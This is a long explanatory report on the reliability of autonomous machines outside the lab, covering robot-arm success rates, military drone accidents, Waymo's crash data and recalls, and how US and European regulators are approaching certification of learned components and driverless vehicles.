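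*Foresight* also shows how failures compound over several steps. A Franka arm running the GR00T N1.5 model succeeded in 48% of 44 attempts to pick up three toys. If each toy is an independent step, the success rate is about 78% per toy, and the arm would clear a floor of ten toys about 9% of the time.

The loss can also be very small when little changes. *Dexterous Point Policy* (2026) trained a robot hand on recordings of people, and it picked and placed single objects successfully 81.7% of the time. With four objects on the table, the success rate was 80.0%. The choice of object made far more difference, with success rates from 70.8% for a tennis ball to 95.8% for a bottle. A team that tested only bottles would have reported a much higher success rate, and its customers would have mistaken the lower rate with other objects for a loss caused by deployment.

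### Uncrewed boats and aircraft

Most of the military evidence comes from accidents. In July 2025 the Navy was testing drone boats off California when one stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, another boat hit its side and went over its deck. A Reuters investigation carried by The Japan Times (2025) reports that the boats came from Saronic and BlackSea Technologies and that the collision was one of several setbacks in the programme. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes it as apparently the first high-profile accident between two drone vessels.

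Weeks earlier, a support boat was towing another BlackSea vessel that suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized, and its captain fell into the water and was rescued. Dawn's version of the Reuters story cites an unnamed person with direct knowledge who blamed both accidents on a combination of human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Navy and both companies declined to comment, so this account comes from a single source.

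The clearest case among aircraft is the YFQ-42A, an uncrewed jet that General Atomics is developing to fly alongside crewed fighters. One crashed shortly after takeoff on 6 April 2026, injuring no one. Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* reports that the company traced the crash to the autopilot's calculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* says the autopilot was a new, high-performance design for this prototype. The type had been flying since August 2025, so either the earlier flights had not exposed the fault or something had changed since.

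Neither the company nor the press says that the faulty calculation came from machine learning. A wrong number in conventional software can cause the loss of an aircraft, so not every failure of an autonomous machine should be blamed on machine learning.

General Atomics changed the software and resumed flights. Stassis (2026) reports in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* that by December a YFQ-42A had fired an air-to-air missile from its internal bay at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. This is progress, but it was a single launch in secluded airspace.

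All these accidents happened in tests, which are run partly to find faults. Without knowing how many hours the machines operated and how many times their crews had to step in, outsiders cannot tell whether the machines are unreliable or the military is testing them hard.

### Waymo's crash record

Driverless taxis have by far the best field data, but studies usually compare them with human drivers rather than with the cars' own earlier tests. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Kusano and others at Waymo, covers 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* gives the study's main results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers, 96% fewer intersection crashes and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians.

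*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study released as a preprint by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found broadly similar results for crashes from 2021 to 2024. The main difficulty was that Waymo had to report even tiny scrapes, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the description of every incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. The answer was yes for only 22% of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles, even counting doubtful cases.

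Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). It was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure comes from two crashes.

The study includes too few of the rarest crashes to support firm conclusions about them. Waymo had no fatal crashes in this period, but at the human rate it would have had only about one. It had three crashes with cyclists, slightly more per mile than human drivers, but the uncertainty ranges from 62% fewer to 269% more.

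The injury figures somewhat overstate Waymo's safety, because nobody inside an empty car can get hurt. About half of the cars in the 64 crashes were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a single-author preprint on all US operators, estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity. Among the more serious crashes, someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human-driven ones. With passengers on board, the driverless figure rises to 44%, still well below the human one.

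Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't rely on reading crash reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than for drivers in general. The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have automatic safety aids.

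Three kinds of evidence favour Waymo, and only a large and consistent error would reverse that result. But the evidence covers only one company in a few cities. Cruise, a former competitor, had 41 comparable driverless crashes before it stopped operating without drivers in 2023, but too little public mileage to calculate a rate. Teoh and colleagues also left out freeways, where 22% of the human drivers' crashes happened, because Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways at the time.

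### School buses, roadworks and floods

Waymo's recall filings, which contain the company's own account of what went wrong, give a different picture. A carmaker that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. For Waymo, a recall usually means a software update.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 cars. From September 2025, some cars stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing, then drove on before the bus had finished loading. The software had long had a rule against blocking buses and other priority vehicles, but the rule caused no such problem until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could treat a car waiting correctly behind a school bus as blocking it, and move the car off. Police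 issued 12 citations, and there were no collisions.

Waymo installed a fix in November and filed the recall in December. In January 2026 its cars illegally passed a stopped school bus again, and Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that federal accident investigators are looking into it. Nobody has said publicly whether the cause was the same.

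The roadworks recall followed Waymo's expansion onto freeways, which had begun only the year before, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the sequence:

- On 11 April 2026 one car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks, and on 19 April five more did.
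- Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made the cars better at recognising and responding to closures.
- On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where work was under way.
- Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 cars, updated their software and began to return to freeways on 25 June.

That same spring, Waymo recalled about 3,800 cars because on faster roads they might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). An empty car had driven into a flooded lane in San Antonio on 20 April.

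### Why a safer driver can still make strange mistakes

A fleet could have a serious but rare fault and still have a low crash rate, because the rate is an average over all the miles the fleet drives. Waymo says it had driven 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025. It passed 200 million in February, so it was driving at least 15 million miles a month. At that pace, it drove about 18 million miles or more between the first and last roadworks incidents. If all 13 cars had crashed, they would have added roughly 0.7 crashes per million miles to the rate that Teoh and colleagues found, bringing it to about 2, which is still half the rate for human drivers.

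The reduction in crashes comes from common situations. A computer doesn't get drunk or sleepy or look at a phone, so it avoids many of the ordinary crashes that human drivers have. In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than people did. Closed ramps are rare, but most people understand what a line of cones means even if they have never seen that layout.

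Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often before it decided on the recall. But people make these mistakes independently, while every car in a fleet has the same software, so a fault can show up in seven cars in one day. Passengers and road workers would be right to find that alarming, even if they were safer on average.

The fault might also have been much more dangerous than it appeared from its record. No car hurt anyone while passing a school bus, but 12 citations without a collision are weak evidence that the next child would have been safe. Crash rates count only past crashes, so they can miss the danger of a rare fault that may not have caused harm yet.

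Teoh and colleagues also argue that beating a human average that includes drunk and distracted drivers doesn't make a system safe. Beating that average is a good reason to let these cars carry passengers on the roads where they have a record, but it doesn't justify moving them to a new kind of road without fresh evidence.

### What causes the loss

Several things change at once when a machine leaves the laboratory. The table gives an example of each and a way to test it separately.

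| Cause | Example | A test that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | Flooded lanes and freeway roadworks | Run the same software on familiar and unfamiliar scenes |
| Simulation gap | An air-combat agent that pilots found too aggressive on the real jet | Replay real runs in the simulator and compare |
| Hardware wear | A camera knocked slightly out of line | Repeat the laboratory test with the used machine |
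| Communication loss | The data link at DARPA's 2015 finals | Cut the link on purpose |
| Software update | Waymo's August 2025 release | Run the old and new versions on the same scenes |
| Operator error | The Navy's boats, according to one source | Give several operators the same task |
| Removal of the supervisor | A taxi that loses its safety driver | Count the accidents that supervisors had prevented |

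The cause of the school-bus fault is unusually clear, because the cars behaved properly until one release changed them. More often the causes overlap. In its filing on the roadworks, Waymo said that the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The first is a planning fault and the second a perception fault, and engineers would fix them differently.

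Hardware wear gets the least attention, since research robots work for short periods close to the people who maintain them. But small changes can matter. If a knock to TaxiNet's camera added a constant 1 degree to its heading estimate, the error would use up 40% of the aircraft's 1.5-metre allowance, even though the network had not changed since it passed its tests.

Removing the supervisor may cause the largest loss of reliability. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours and its safety driver catches 19 out of 20. Testers would see one accident in 20,000 hours. Without the driver, accidents would be 20 times as frequent with the same software. Waymo's data aren't enough to measure this effect in practice. Of its 89 crashes serious enough to report to police, 25 happened outside driverless operation, but the company publishes mileage only for driverless trips.

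### Measures that would make results comparable

Interventions per hour is the most useful single addition, because a developer can record it in the laboratory, on a test site and in service. Developers have to define what counts as an intervention. A robot that stands still needs no help, so they should also report interventions per completed task. Nervous supervisors step in more often than relaxed ones, so developers should replay each intervention in simulation to estimate what would have happened without it. Remote help should count as an intervention too. Teoh and colleagues want crash reports to distinguish a remote person who drives the car from one who only advises it, which the federal data don't currently do.

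Failures also need grading by severity, but the obvious signs of severity can mislead. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow, against 159 in which the other vehicle did. Owners tow an automated car whenever it can't resume driving itself, sometimes because of a broken sensor, so the difference doesn't mean that the automated cars were damaged more badly. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of a serious crash, reversing accidents appeared about ten times as common among driverless cars as among human drivers, but none qualified as serious when only the other vehicle's tow counted.

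The content of a crash record also depends on who writes it. Jang used a language model to classify crashes from the operators' descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only 7 of them that way. Standard fields for damage and injury leave less room for this kind of framing. Teoh and colleagues recommend these fields, along with monthly mileage for each location that separates driverless from supervised operation.

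Robot developers could adopt much of this with little extra work. They could publish every attempt, not only the good ones, list the objects that were new to the robot, and count each time a person put something back in place. After deployment, they could bring a sample of the customer's tasks back to the laboratory and run them on the same machine. If the robot does well, the loss comes from the customer's site; otherwise, the original tests were too easy.

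## How can a learned component be certified for a civil aircraft?

The maker of an automatic taxiing system would need the FAA's approval before an airline could use it. For aircraft software, the FAA looks mainly at how engineers specified, wrote and checked the program, so a long record of successful runs would not be enough. This approach works poorly for learned components, and regulators in the US and Europe are still working on a substitute. For now, they want to start with uses in which a failure would do limited harm.

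### How the FAA approves aircraft software

FAA regulations require each aircraft system to perform its intended function without adding an unacceptable hazard. Engineers first work out what would happen if the function failed, and the worst effect determines the software's design assurance level. DO-178C specifies how much work that level requires. It does not assign software a failure rate, because nobody could test a program for the billions of hours the strictest targets would require.

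| Worst effect of a failure | Level | Objectives in DO-178C | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | A | 71 | Every statement, every decision, and every condition within a decision |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | B | 69 | Every statement and every decision |
| Major: much smaller safety margins | C | 62 | Every statement |
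| Minor: slightly smaller safety margins | D | 26 | No requirement |
| No safety effect | E | 0 | No requirement |

The hand-written steering law in the taxiing system would suit this process. Suppose the top requirement is that the aircraft follow the centreline. Engineers turn this into a software requirement to steer towards the line based on the distance and heading errors, and then into a detailed requirement that gives the formula, $-0.74\,p - 0.44\,\theta$. A programmer writes the matching line of code. Reviewers check each step against the one before, and they can trace the line of code up to its requirement and down to a test.

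Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests exercise. Suppose the software turns on automatic steering if the aircraft is on the ground and moving at less than 10 metres per second. One test with both conditions true runs every statement, which is enough for level C. Level B also needs a test in which the steering stays off. Level A needs three tests, which together show that each condition can change the result by itself. If the tests for all the requirements never run some of the code, either a requirement is missing or the program does something unintended.

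### Why a trained network doesn't fit

The same process breaks down at several points when engineers apply it to the taxiing network:

1. **Detailed requirements.** Engineers can require an estimate within 0.5 metres of the truth. They can't write the detailed requirements that should come next, because nobody knows how to describe every view of a centreline in terms a programmer could code. In the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the trained network itself takes the place of these requirements.
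2. **Traceability and review.** The larger taxiing network has over two million parameters, and nobody can say which requirement a particular one serves. Reviewers can still check the code that multiplies and adds the numbers, since that is ordinary software. But the network's behaviour depends on the numbers, and a reviewer can't tell a good one from a bad one by reading it.
3. **Coverage.** A single test can exercise 100% of a network's code, as three engineers from Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace point out (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*). Every image goes through the same multiplications. A network with random parameters would reach the same coverage, so the measure no longer reveals missing tests or unwanted behaviour.
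4. **Failure analysis.** Engineers normally list the ways a part can fail and work out the effect of each. With a network, they may be unable to identify the failures in advance.
5. **Transfer to the aircraft.** Developers train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a much smaller one. The conversion can slightly change its answers.

At level D, however, DO-178C does not require engineers to trace code to detailed requirements or measure structural coverage. They mainly have to show that the software meets its overall requirements, which is much easier to do for a network. Approval at level D is therefore little evidence that a network could pass at level C or above.

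### The FAA's 2024 roadmap

The FAA released its AI safety roadmap in August 2024 (Pham, 2024, *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*). The agency expects its existing regulations to work for learned components because they state what a system must achieve, not how to build it. However, the guidance on how to show compliance needs to change. The FAA writes on its web page *Technical Discipline* that assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

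The plan follows seven principles. The FAA wants to work within existing aviation rules, limit itself to safety, proceed step by step, gain experience where the risk is low, use industry standards, treat AI that is fixed after training differently from AI that keeps learning in use, and avoid describing AI as a person. In its view, software can do an autopilot's job but cannot be a copilot, because calling it one would make it less clear that the designer is accountable for what the network does.

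Learned AI stays fixed in service, so a manufacturer can assure it before release. The manufacturer must assure each retrained version again, which limits how often it can update the system. For learning AI, which changes in use, the FAA would have to judge the learning process. That might require new regulations, such as periodic recertification. The FAA gives this work a low priority and in 2024 expected it to remain at an early research stage for more than three years.

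The plan to start with lower-risk aircraft relies on what the FAA calls the safety continuum, the idea that society expects much more safety from a scheduled airliner than from a small drone. Software that could make an airliner lose control would normally need level A, while the FAA suggests that level D may be enough on a small drone. Manufacturers could therefore try learned flight controls on drones years before anyone proposed them for an airliner.

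This is a sensible way to find out how learned components fail and which checks catch the failures, but it can't supply the missing evidence for airliners. Ten thousand drone hours without a failure would show only that failures happen less often than about once every 3,300 hours, and the drones would have flown in different conditions from airliners. The FAA still needs a different kind of argument for level A, and in 2024 it thought agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years.

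The FAA planned draft policies for late 2024 and papers on particular uses of machine learning for early 2026, but set no date for general advisory material. It labelled the roadmap Version I and plans to update it periodically. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) still cites the 2024 version.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, an FAA-sponsored study published in June 2026, supports the view that current methods fall short. It evaluates verification and validation methods for uses such as autonomous flight control and collision avoidance, as well as run-time assurance and contingency management (planning what the aircraft does when something goes wrong). It finds that engineers need better ways to handle uncertainty in learned models. It recommends new standards and certification processes made for AI, and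 more research on in-flight monitoring and on how people work with these systems. The project ran from September 2021 to September 2024, so it predates the latest drafts of those standards.

### A development process for learned components

Two standards bodies, SAE International in the US and EUROCAE in Europe, have been working on a joint answer since 2019. Their first product, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), set out where existing standards fail for machine learning. The standard meant to fill those gaps is called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) and the account by Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the draft process, which would apply to the taxiing system roughly as follows:

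1. **Check the hazard.** Engineers assess the effect of a failure as usual. If the result is level A or B, they may not use the standard.
2. **Draw a boundary.** They treat the network and the data processing around it as one unit, the "machine learning constituent". Here it would include the code that shrinks each camera image.
3. **Set requirements.** These include the accuracy of the estimates and the operating conditions.
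4. **Manage the data.** Engineers define what good data means, then collect and prepare it and divide it into training, validation and test sets. They would need pictures from every hour of daylight and every stretch of runway.
5. **Design and train the network.**
6. **Verify the result.** They check the trained network against its requirements and look for errors in the datasets and data processing too.
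7. **Put it on the aircraft.** Conventional standards apply to the code and the hardware. Engineers must also show that the converted network performs as well as the trained one, which they can do only after they have integrated it into the wider software or system.

Step 4 would probably have exposed the gaps in the taxiing network's original training data. It would not have guaranteed a good network, because even the best retrained version failed 14% of its simulated runs. A careful process makes mistakes less likely, but engineers still have to measure how well the trained network performs.

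Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has a similar concern, that the draft puts too much emphasis on the process and too little on the finished network. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for six characteristics and show that the deployed system meets them. The requirements in the table are invented examples.

| Characteristic | What it describes | Possible requirement for the taxiing network |
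|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement with known answers in the data | Average error below 0.2 metres on recorded images |
| Behaviour | Output inside and outside the operating conditions | An estimate by day, and an explicit "no estimate" at night |
| Expected error | Likely error on new images | Below 0.5 metres |
| Level of confidence | Statistical strength of the result | 95% confidence in the 0.5-metre figure |
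| Sensitivity | Change in output after a change in input | Less than 0.1 metres for a small smudge on the lens |
| Data completeness | How well the data cover the valid inputs | Images from every daylight hour and every stretch of runway |

The first issue of the standard covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in service. It leaves out reinforcement learning, so it could cover the taxiing network but not Boeing's route planner, which learned by trial and error. A second issue should add reinforcement learning. The committee also left human factors and information security for separate work.

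The standard is late. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026. In June 2026, *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a presentation from ELISA, a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, gave the expected publication date as the end of 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

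### Learning assurance in Europe

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing general guidance first and then applying it to products, whereas the FAA wants to learn from individual projects before it generalises. EASA's central idea is learning assurance, which means showing that developers have found and corrected the errors in the data and training, and that the network will perform well on new inputs.

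EASA sorts systems by how much they leave to people, according to its paper for Asia-Pacific aviation regulators (EASA, 2026). Level 1 systems assist a person, level 2 systems act automatically under human oversight, and level 3 systems act with little or no human intervention. The taxiing system would be at level 2 if a pilot supervised it and at level 3 if nobody did. These levels are separate from the hazard levels A to E.

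One of EASA's objectives asks applicants to put a number on how well a network generalises. For a network tested on $n$ independent images, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) limits the gap between the measured share of bad estimates and the true share. With 95% confidence, the gap is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}} .$$

With 10,000 test images, the bound is about 1.4 percentage points. But it holds only if the images come from the same mix of conditions as real use, so the applicant also has to justify the choice of images. EASA therefore has separate objectives for data quality. It also expects developers to be able to explain the network's behaviour to inspectors and to give pilots explanations they can use in flight.

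At first, EASA will accept only networks that learn from labelled examples before use, and it will not accept any in software at level A or B. It does not lower the required level just because the network is a small part of a larger system. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA took the same approach in its first project.

None of the European material on learning assurance was a final rule as of September 2026. EASA published its first proposed regulations in November 2025, partly to meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act. They cover systems that assist or work with people. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to them by September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. EASA (2026) also released a new draft of its technical guidance in June, adding reinforcement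 learning and level 3 systems, and took comments until 12 August.

Manufacturers worry that the FAA and EASA will require separate sets of evidence for the same network. In June 2026 the two agencies agreed to hold regular leadership reviews of certification pathways and flight-deck automation (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*). A standard that both agencies accept would help more.

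### An assurance case for the taxiing system

When no accepted checklist exists, a manufacturer can argue for safety directly in an assurance case. The FAA and NASA are exploring a framework for such arguments called the Overarching Properties. An applicant has to establish three of them:

- *Intent*: the specified behaviour is what the users need.
- *Correctness*: the system does what the specification says in foreseeable conditions.
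- *Innocuity*: anything else the system does causes no unacceptable harm.

The FAA considers innocuity the hardest to show for AI, because engineers can't easily list what else a network might do.

For the taxiing system, the main claim might be that it will not steer the aircraft off this runway in daylight. The argument is the reasoning for why smaller claims, each with its own evidence, would together make the main claim true. A good case also includes challenges, which some engineers call defeaters. A challenge may be a reason to think that a claim is false, that the evidence is unreliable, or that the evidence, even if sound, does not support the claim.

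Here the argument is that the aircraft can't leave a 20-metre-wide runway if it always stays near the middle or stops safely. A short version of the case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Intent: staying within 1.5 metres of the centreline keeps the wheels on the runway | Measurements of the runway and the aircraft | A narrow taxiway would leave less room |
| Correctness: the steering law keeps within 1.5 metres if the estimates are within 0.5 metres and 1 degree | Calculation from the equations of motion | The equations ignore skidding |
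| Correctness: the network's estimates are that accurate | More than 4,000 simulated runs | In nearly half of them, the aircraft failed to follow the line as required |
| Innocuity: if the camera image is unfamiliar, a monitor stops the aircraft in time | Simulated trials in bad weather | The monitor's threshold came from trials in the same mix of weather |

Engineers could answer the first two challenges by restricting the system to this runway and to dry pavement. The third challenge defeats the claim it addresses, because the runs are evidence against the network's accuracy. Excluding the runway crossing would help, but the best retrained network still did badly elsewhere, so the case does not justify approval. Developers can still use the case to decide what to fix, since they can replace the network and keep the first two claims.

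### Putting a number on confidence

An assurance case can include the probability that a claim is true. Under DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, Asaadi and colleagues tried to calculate this probability for a claim about the accuracy of a neural network used in aircraft taxiing. They modelled the network's errors with a Gaussian process, which predicts the error on a new image from the errors on similar images.

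A simplified version with one known image shows how this works. Let $e$ be the network's error on that image, and let $k$ measure how similar a new image is, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If errors typically have a spread of 1 metre, the model predicts

$$\text{error} = k\,e, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{1-k^2}\ \text{metres}.$$

Suppose the known error is 0.2 metres. For a very similar image ($k = 0.9$), the modelled probability that the error is within 0.5 metres is 71%. For an unfamiliar image ($k = 0.1$), it falls to 38%. The probability depends on both the network's earlier performance and how similar the new image is to the earlier ones.

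The team trained the taxiing network on clear images taken at noon. It then ran the network on 5,600 clear and overcast noon images and used 600 of them to fit the error model. On other images from the same conditions, 68% of the actual errors fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, as expected. Only 91% fell within two standard deviations, compared with an expected 95%, so errors outside that range were nearly twice as common as the model predicted.

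The errors outside the model's limits also came in a row. During the first 350 or so images of one clear-noon sequence, the model was very uncertain, and some errors still fell outside its limits. The conditions were familiar, but the team suspected that the 600 images had not covered them well enough. In fog or evening light, the model's uncertainty rose noticeably, which could be a useful warning that conditions had changed.

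Such a model gives a developer a much better idea of which estimates to trust than a single accuracy figure. But a regulator should be careful about using the model's probabilities in an assurance case. They depend on the assumption that errors follow a bell curve, and on features that the taxiing network extracts from each image. If the network misses a faint marking, the error model may miss it too. Multiplying the probabilities of several claims would add another problem, because a single cause, such as glare, can make several claims false at once.

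### Do assurance cases invite confirmation bias?

A team that sets out to argue that its system is safe will tend to look for supporting evidence. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raised this objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She wants safety analysts to try to show that a system is unsafe.

The best-known example of the problem is a British military patrol aircraft, a Nimrod, that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review published in 2009, found that the case had missed the main dangers and that the people responsible for it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

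Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, focusing them on the risks, and renaming them "risk cases". Other defenders want people outside the development team to write challenges to the case, which would remain incomplete until someone had answered them. They can also point out that a checklist is open to the same bias, because engineers can look for evidence that they have complied and overlook a hazard that isn't on the list.

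The objection is convincing against a case that a developer writes and reviews alone. Outside challengers help only if they have enough time, access to the data and the power to delay approval. They can be very useful, as when a search by researchers at Berkeley and Boeing exposed the taxiing system's failures at the runway crossing. There is little direct evidence on whether assurance cases or checklists let more hazards through. But no accepted checklist exists yet for learned components at levels A and B, so an explicit argument with independent challenges is the better available option.

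### What regulators have approved so far

The clearest US example is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computing. Collins and the FAA chose it as a low-risk trial at level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins described the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results, and agreed with the FAA on how this evidence could satisfy the regulations. The FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, a document used to settle new questions in a particular project.

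Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, conclude from the project that novel learning algorithms can be certified under existing processes. However, the issue paper approves a method of showing compliance, not a product. The network is also an unusually easy case because engineers can run the conventional algorithm on any input to find the right altitude and compare the network's answer with it. They have no such reference for images from a wing camera.

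In 2025, the same engineers expected the European regulator, EASA, to issue its first formal approvals by the end of that year. EASA's September 2026 paper lists guidance, proposed rules and research among the agency's recent work, but no approved product. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, a July 2026 article in the trade magazine Military & Aerospace Electronics, still described AI as supporting airline operations without flying the aircraft.

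Learned components cannot yet be certified at Levels A and B, because EASA does not accept them there and the standards committee has not agreed on guidance. A designer could try to keep the network out of those levels by adding an independent monitor and a conventional backup. The FAA is interested in this approach, but asks in its roadmap why the backup should not fly the aircraft all the time if it can guarantee safety.

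## What must driverless vehicles and workplace robots show before use?

An airline cannot use an automatic taxiing system until the FAA approves it, but a carmaker needs no such federal approval. The carmaker itself declares that its vehicle meets the federal standards, and as of November 2026 those standards contained no test of how well a driverless car drives. Safety standards for industrial robots are detailed but voluntary, and the one for legged robots is still a draft.

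### How self-certification works

The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards set requirements for equipment such as brakes, lamps and airbags. A manufacturer certifies that its vehicle complies and then starts selling it. NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, can later inspect vehicles, investigate possible defects and order a recall. In Europe, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before the maker may sell it.

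Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, declared that its vehicle, which has no steering wheel or pedals, met federal safety standards. NHTSA inspected two of the vehicles and in December 2024 reported several apparent violations. Zoox then applied for an exemption to demonstrate the vehicles. NHTSA granted it in August 2025 on the condition that Zoox cover or remove every statement that the vehicles complied. Requiring approval before use would probably have exposed the apparent violations sooner.

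If a company instead adds driverless software to an ordinary car and keeps the steering wheel, pedals and mirrors, the equipment still complies and the software needs no federal approval.

### Standards written for human drivers

The federal brake standard requires a foot pedal, which a car without a driver doesn't need. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to drop that requirement for cars without manual controls but keep the required stopping distances. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that for these cars the measurement would start when the software sends the braking command. The test would therefore leave out the time the software takes to detect a hazard. At 100 km/h, a car whose software detected a pedestrian one second late would travel an extra 28 metres before braking and could still pass.

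NHTSA has proposed similar changes to its rules on gear displays, windscreen wipers and tyre labels. An October proposal would set requirements for optional cyan lamps that show when a car is driving itself, according to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026). None of these proposals would add a driving test.

Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) reports that NHTSA is relying for now on its power over safety defects, which it says it will use against unsafe automated driving. Waymo's recalls over school buses and roadworks fall under this power. The agency usually uses it only after a car has done something wrong, and without a driving standard it has to establish case by case what counts as a defect.

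### The planned performance standard

In March 2026 NHTSA began work on the first federal performance requirements for automated driving. It wants to identify "behavioral competencies", meaning things a driverless car must be able to do, and a test for each.

By law, a federal vehicle standard must meet a need for safety, be practicable and be stated in objective terms. Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* reports that NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wants a manufacturer to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle passes. An objective test suits self-certification because the manufacturer can run it itself.

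Suppose one test required a car to approach a stopped school bus at 40 km/h, halt at least 6 metres away and wait until the bus's lights went off. This test would be objective but very narrow. Ten clean runs would show, with 95% confidence, only that the car succeeds at least 74% of the time in those conditions, and a developer could train its software on that exact scene. Randomly varying the weather and the bus's position would make the test harder to game, but a manufacturer could no longer be sure of passing. A pass would also mean little unless manufacturers repeated the test for each new software release, since Waymo's school-bus fault began with an update.

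To speed up the work, NHTSA is funding A2SCEND, a consortium with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, an affiliate of the standards body SAE International. The partnership will spend $5 million over three years gathering data and bringing experts together, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. NSF awarded more than twice that amount in the first round of its own safety programme.

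The timetable is tight, as Morrison expects the first standard before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, but a three-year consortium announced in July 2026 would run until about mid-2029. NHTSA planned to start by asking for public comments in October 2026. Legal 500's November summary of the agency's new proposals includes some on lighting and tyres but none on this standard.

In June 2026 the United States also backed a different approach by voting for a United Nations regulation on automated driving. The draft, as summarised in NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), requires a manufacturer to have a safety management system, submit a valid safety case (an assurance case) and monitor its vehicles in use. The vote does not by itself bind US manufacturers. A safety case can cover far more situations than a list of tests, but somebody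 has to judge whether its argument is good enough. Relying on that judgement is hard to reconcile with a rule that a manufacturer must be able to apply with certainty.

### Exemptions and the Zoox terms

A car that can't meet an equipment standard needs an exemption, and NHTSA offers two main kinds. One kind, the special exemption, covers purposes such as research, training and demonstrations. From 2016 to 2025, the agency issued special exemptions for more than 460 imported automated vehicles. US-built vehicles have qualified only since April 2025.

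General exemptions, under a regulation called Part 555, allow sales or commercial service. The applicant must show one of the following, and NHTSA must also find that the exemption is in the public interest:

- Compliance would cause substantial economic hardship to a manufacturer that has tried in good faith to comply.
- The exemption would help develop or test a new safety feature at least as safe as the standard.
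- It would help develop or test a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably lowering its safety.
- Compliance would prevent the sale of a vehicle that is at least as safe overall as one that complies.

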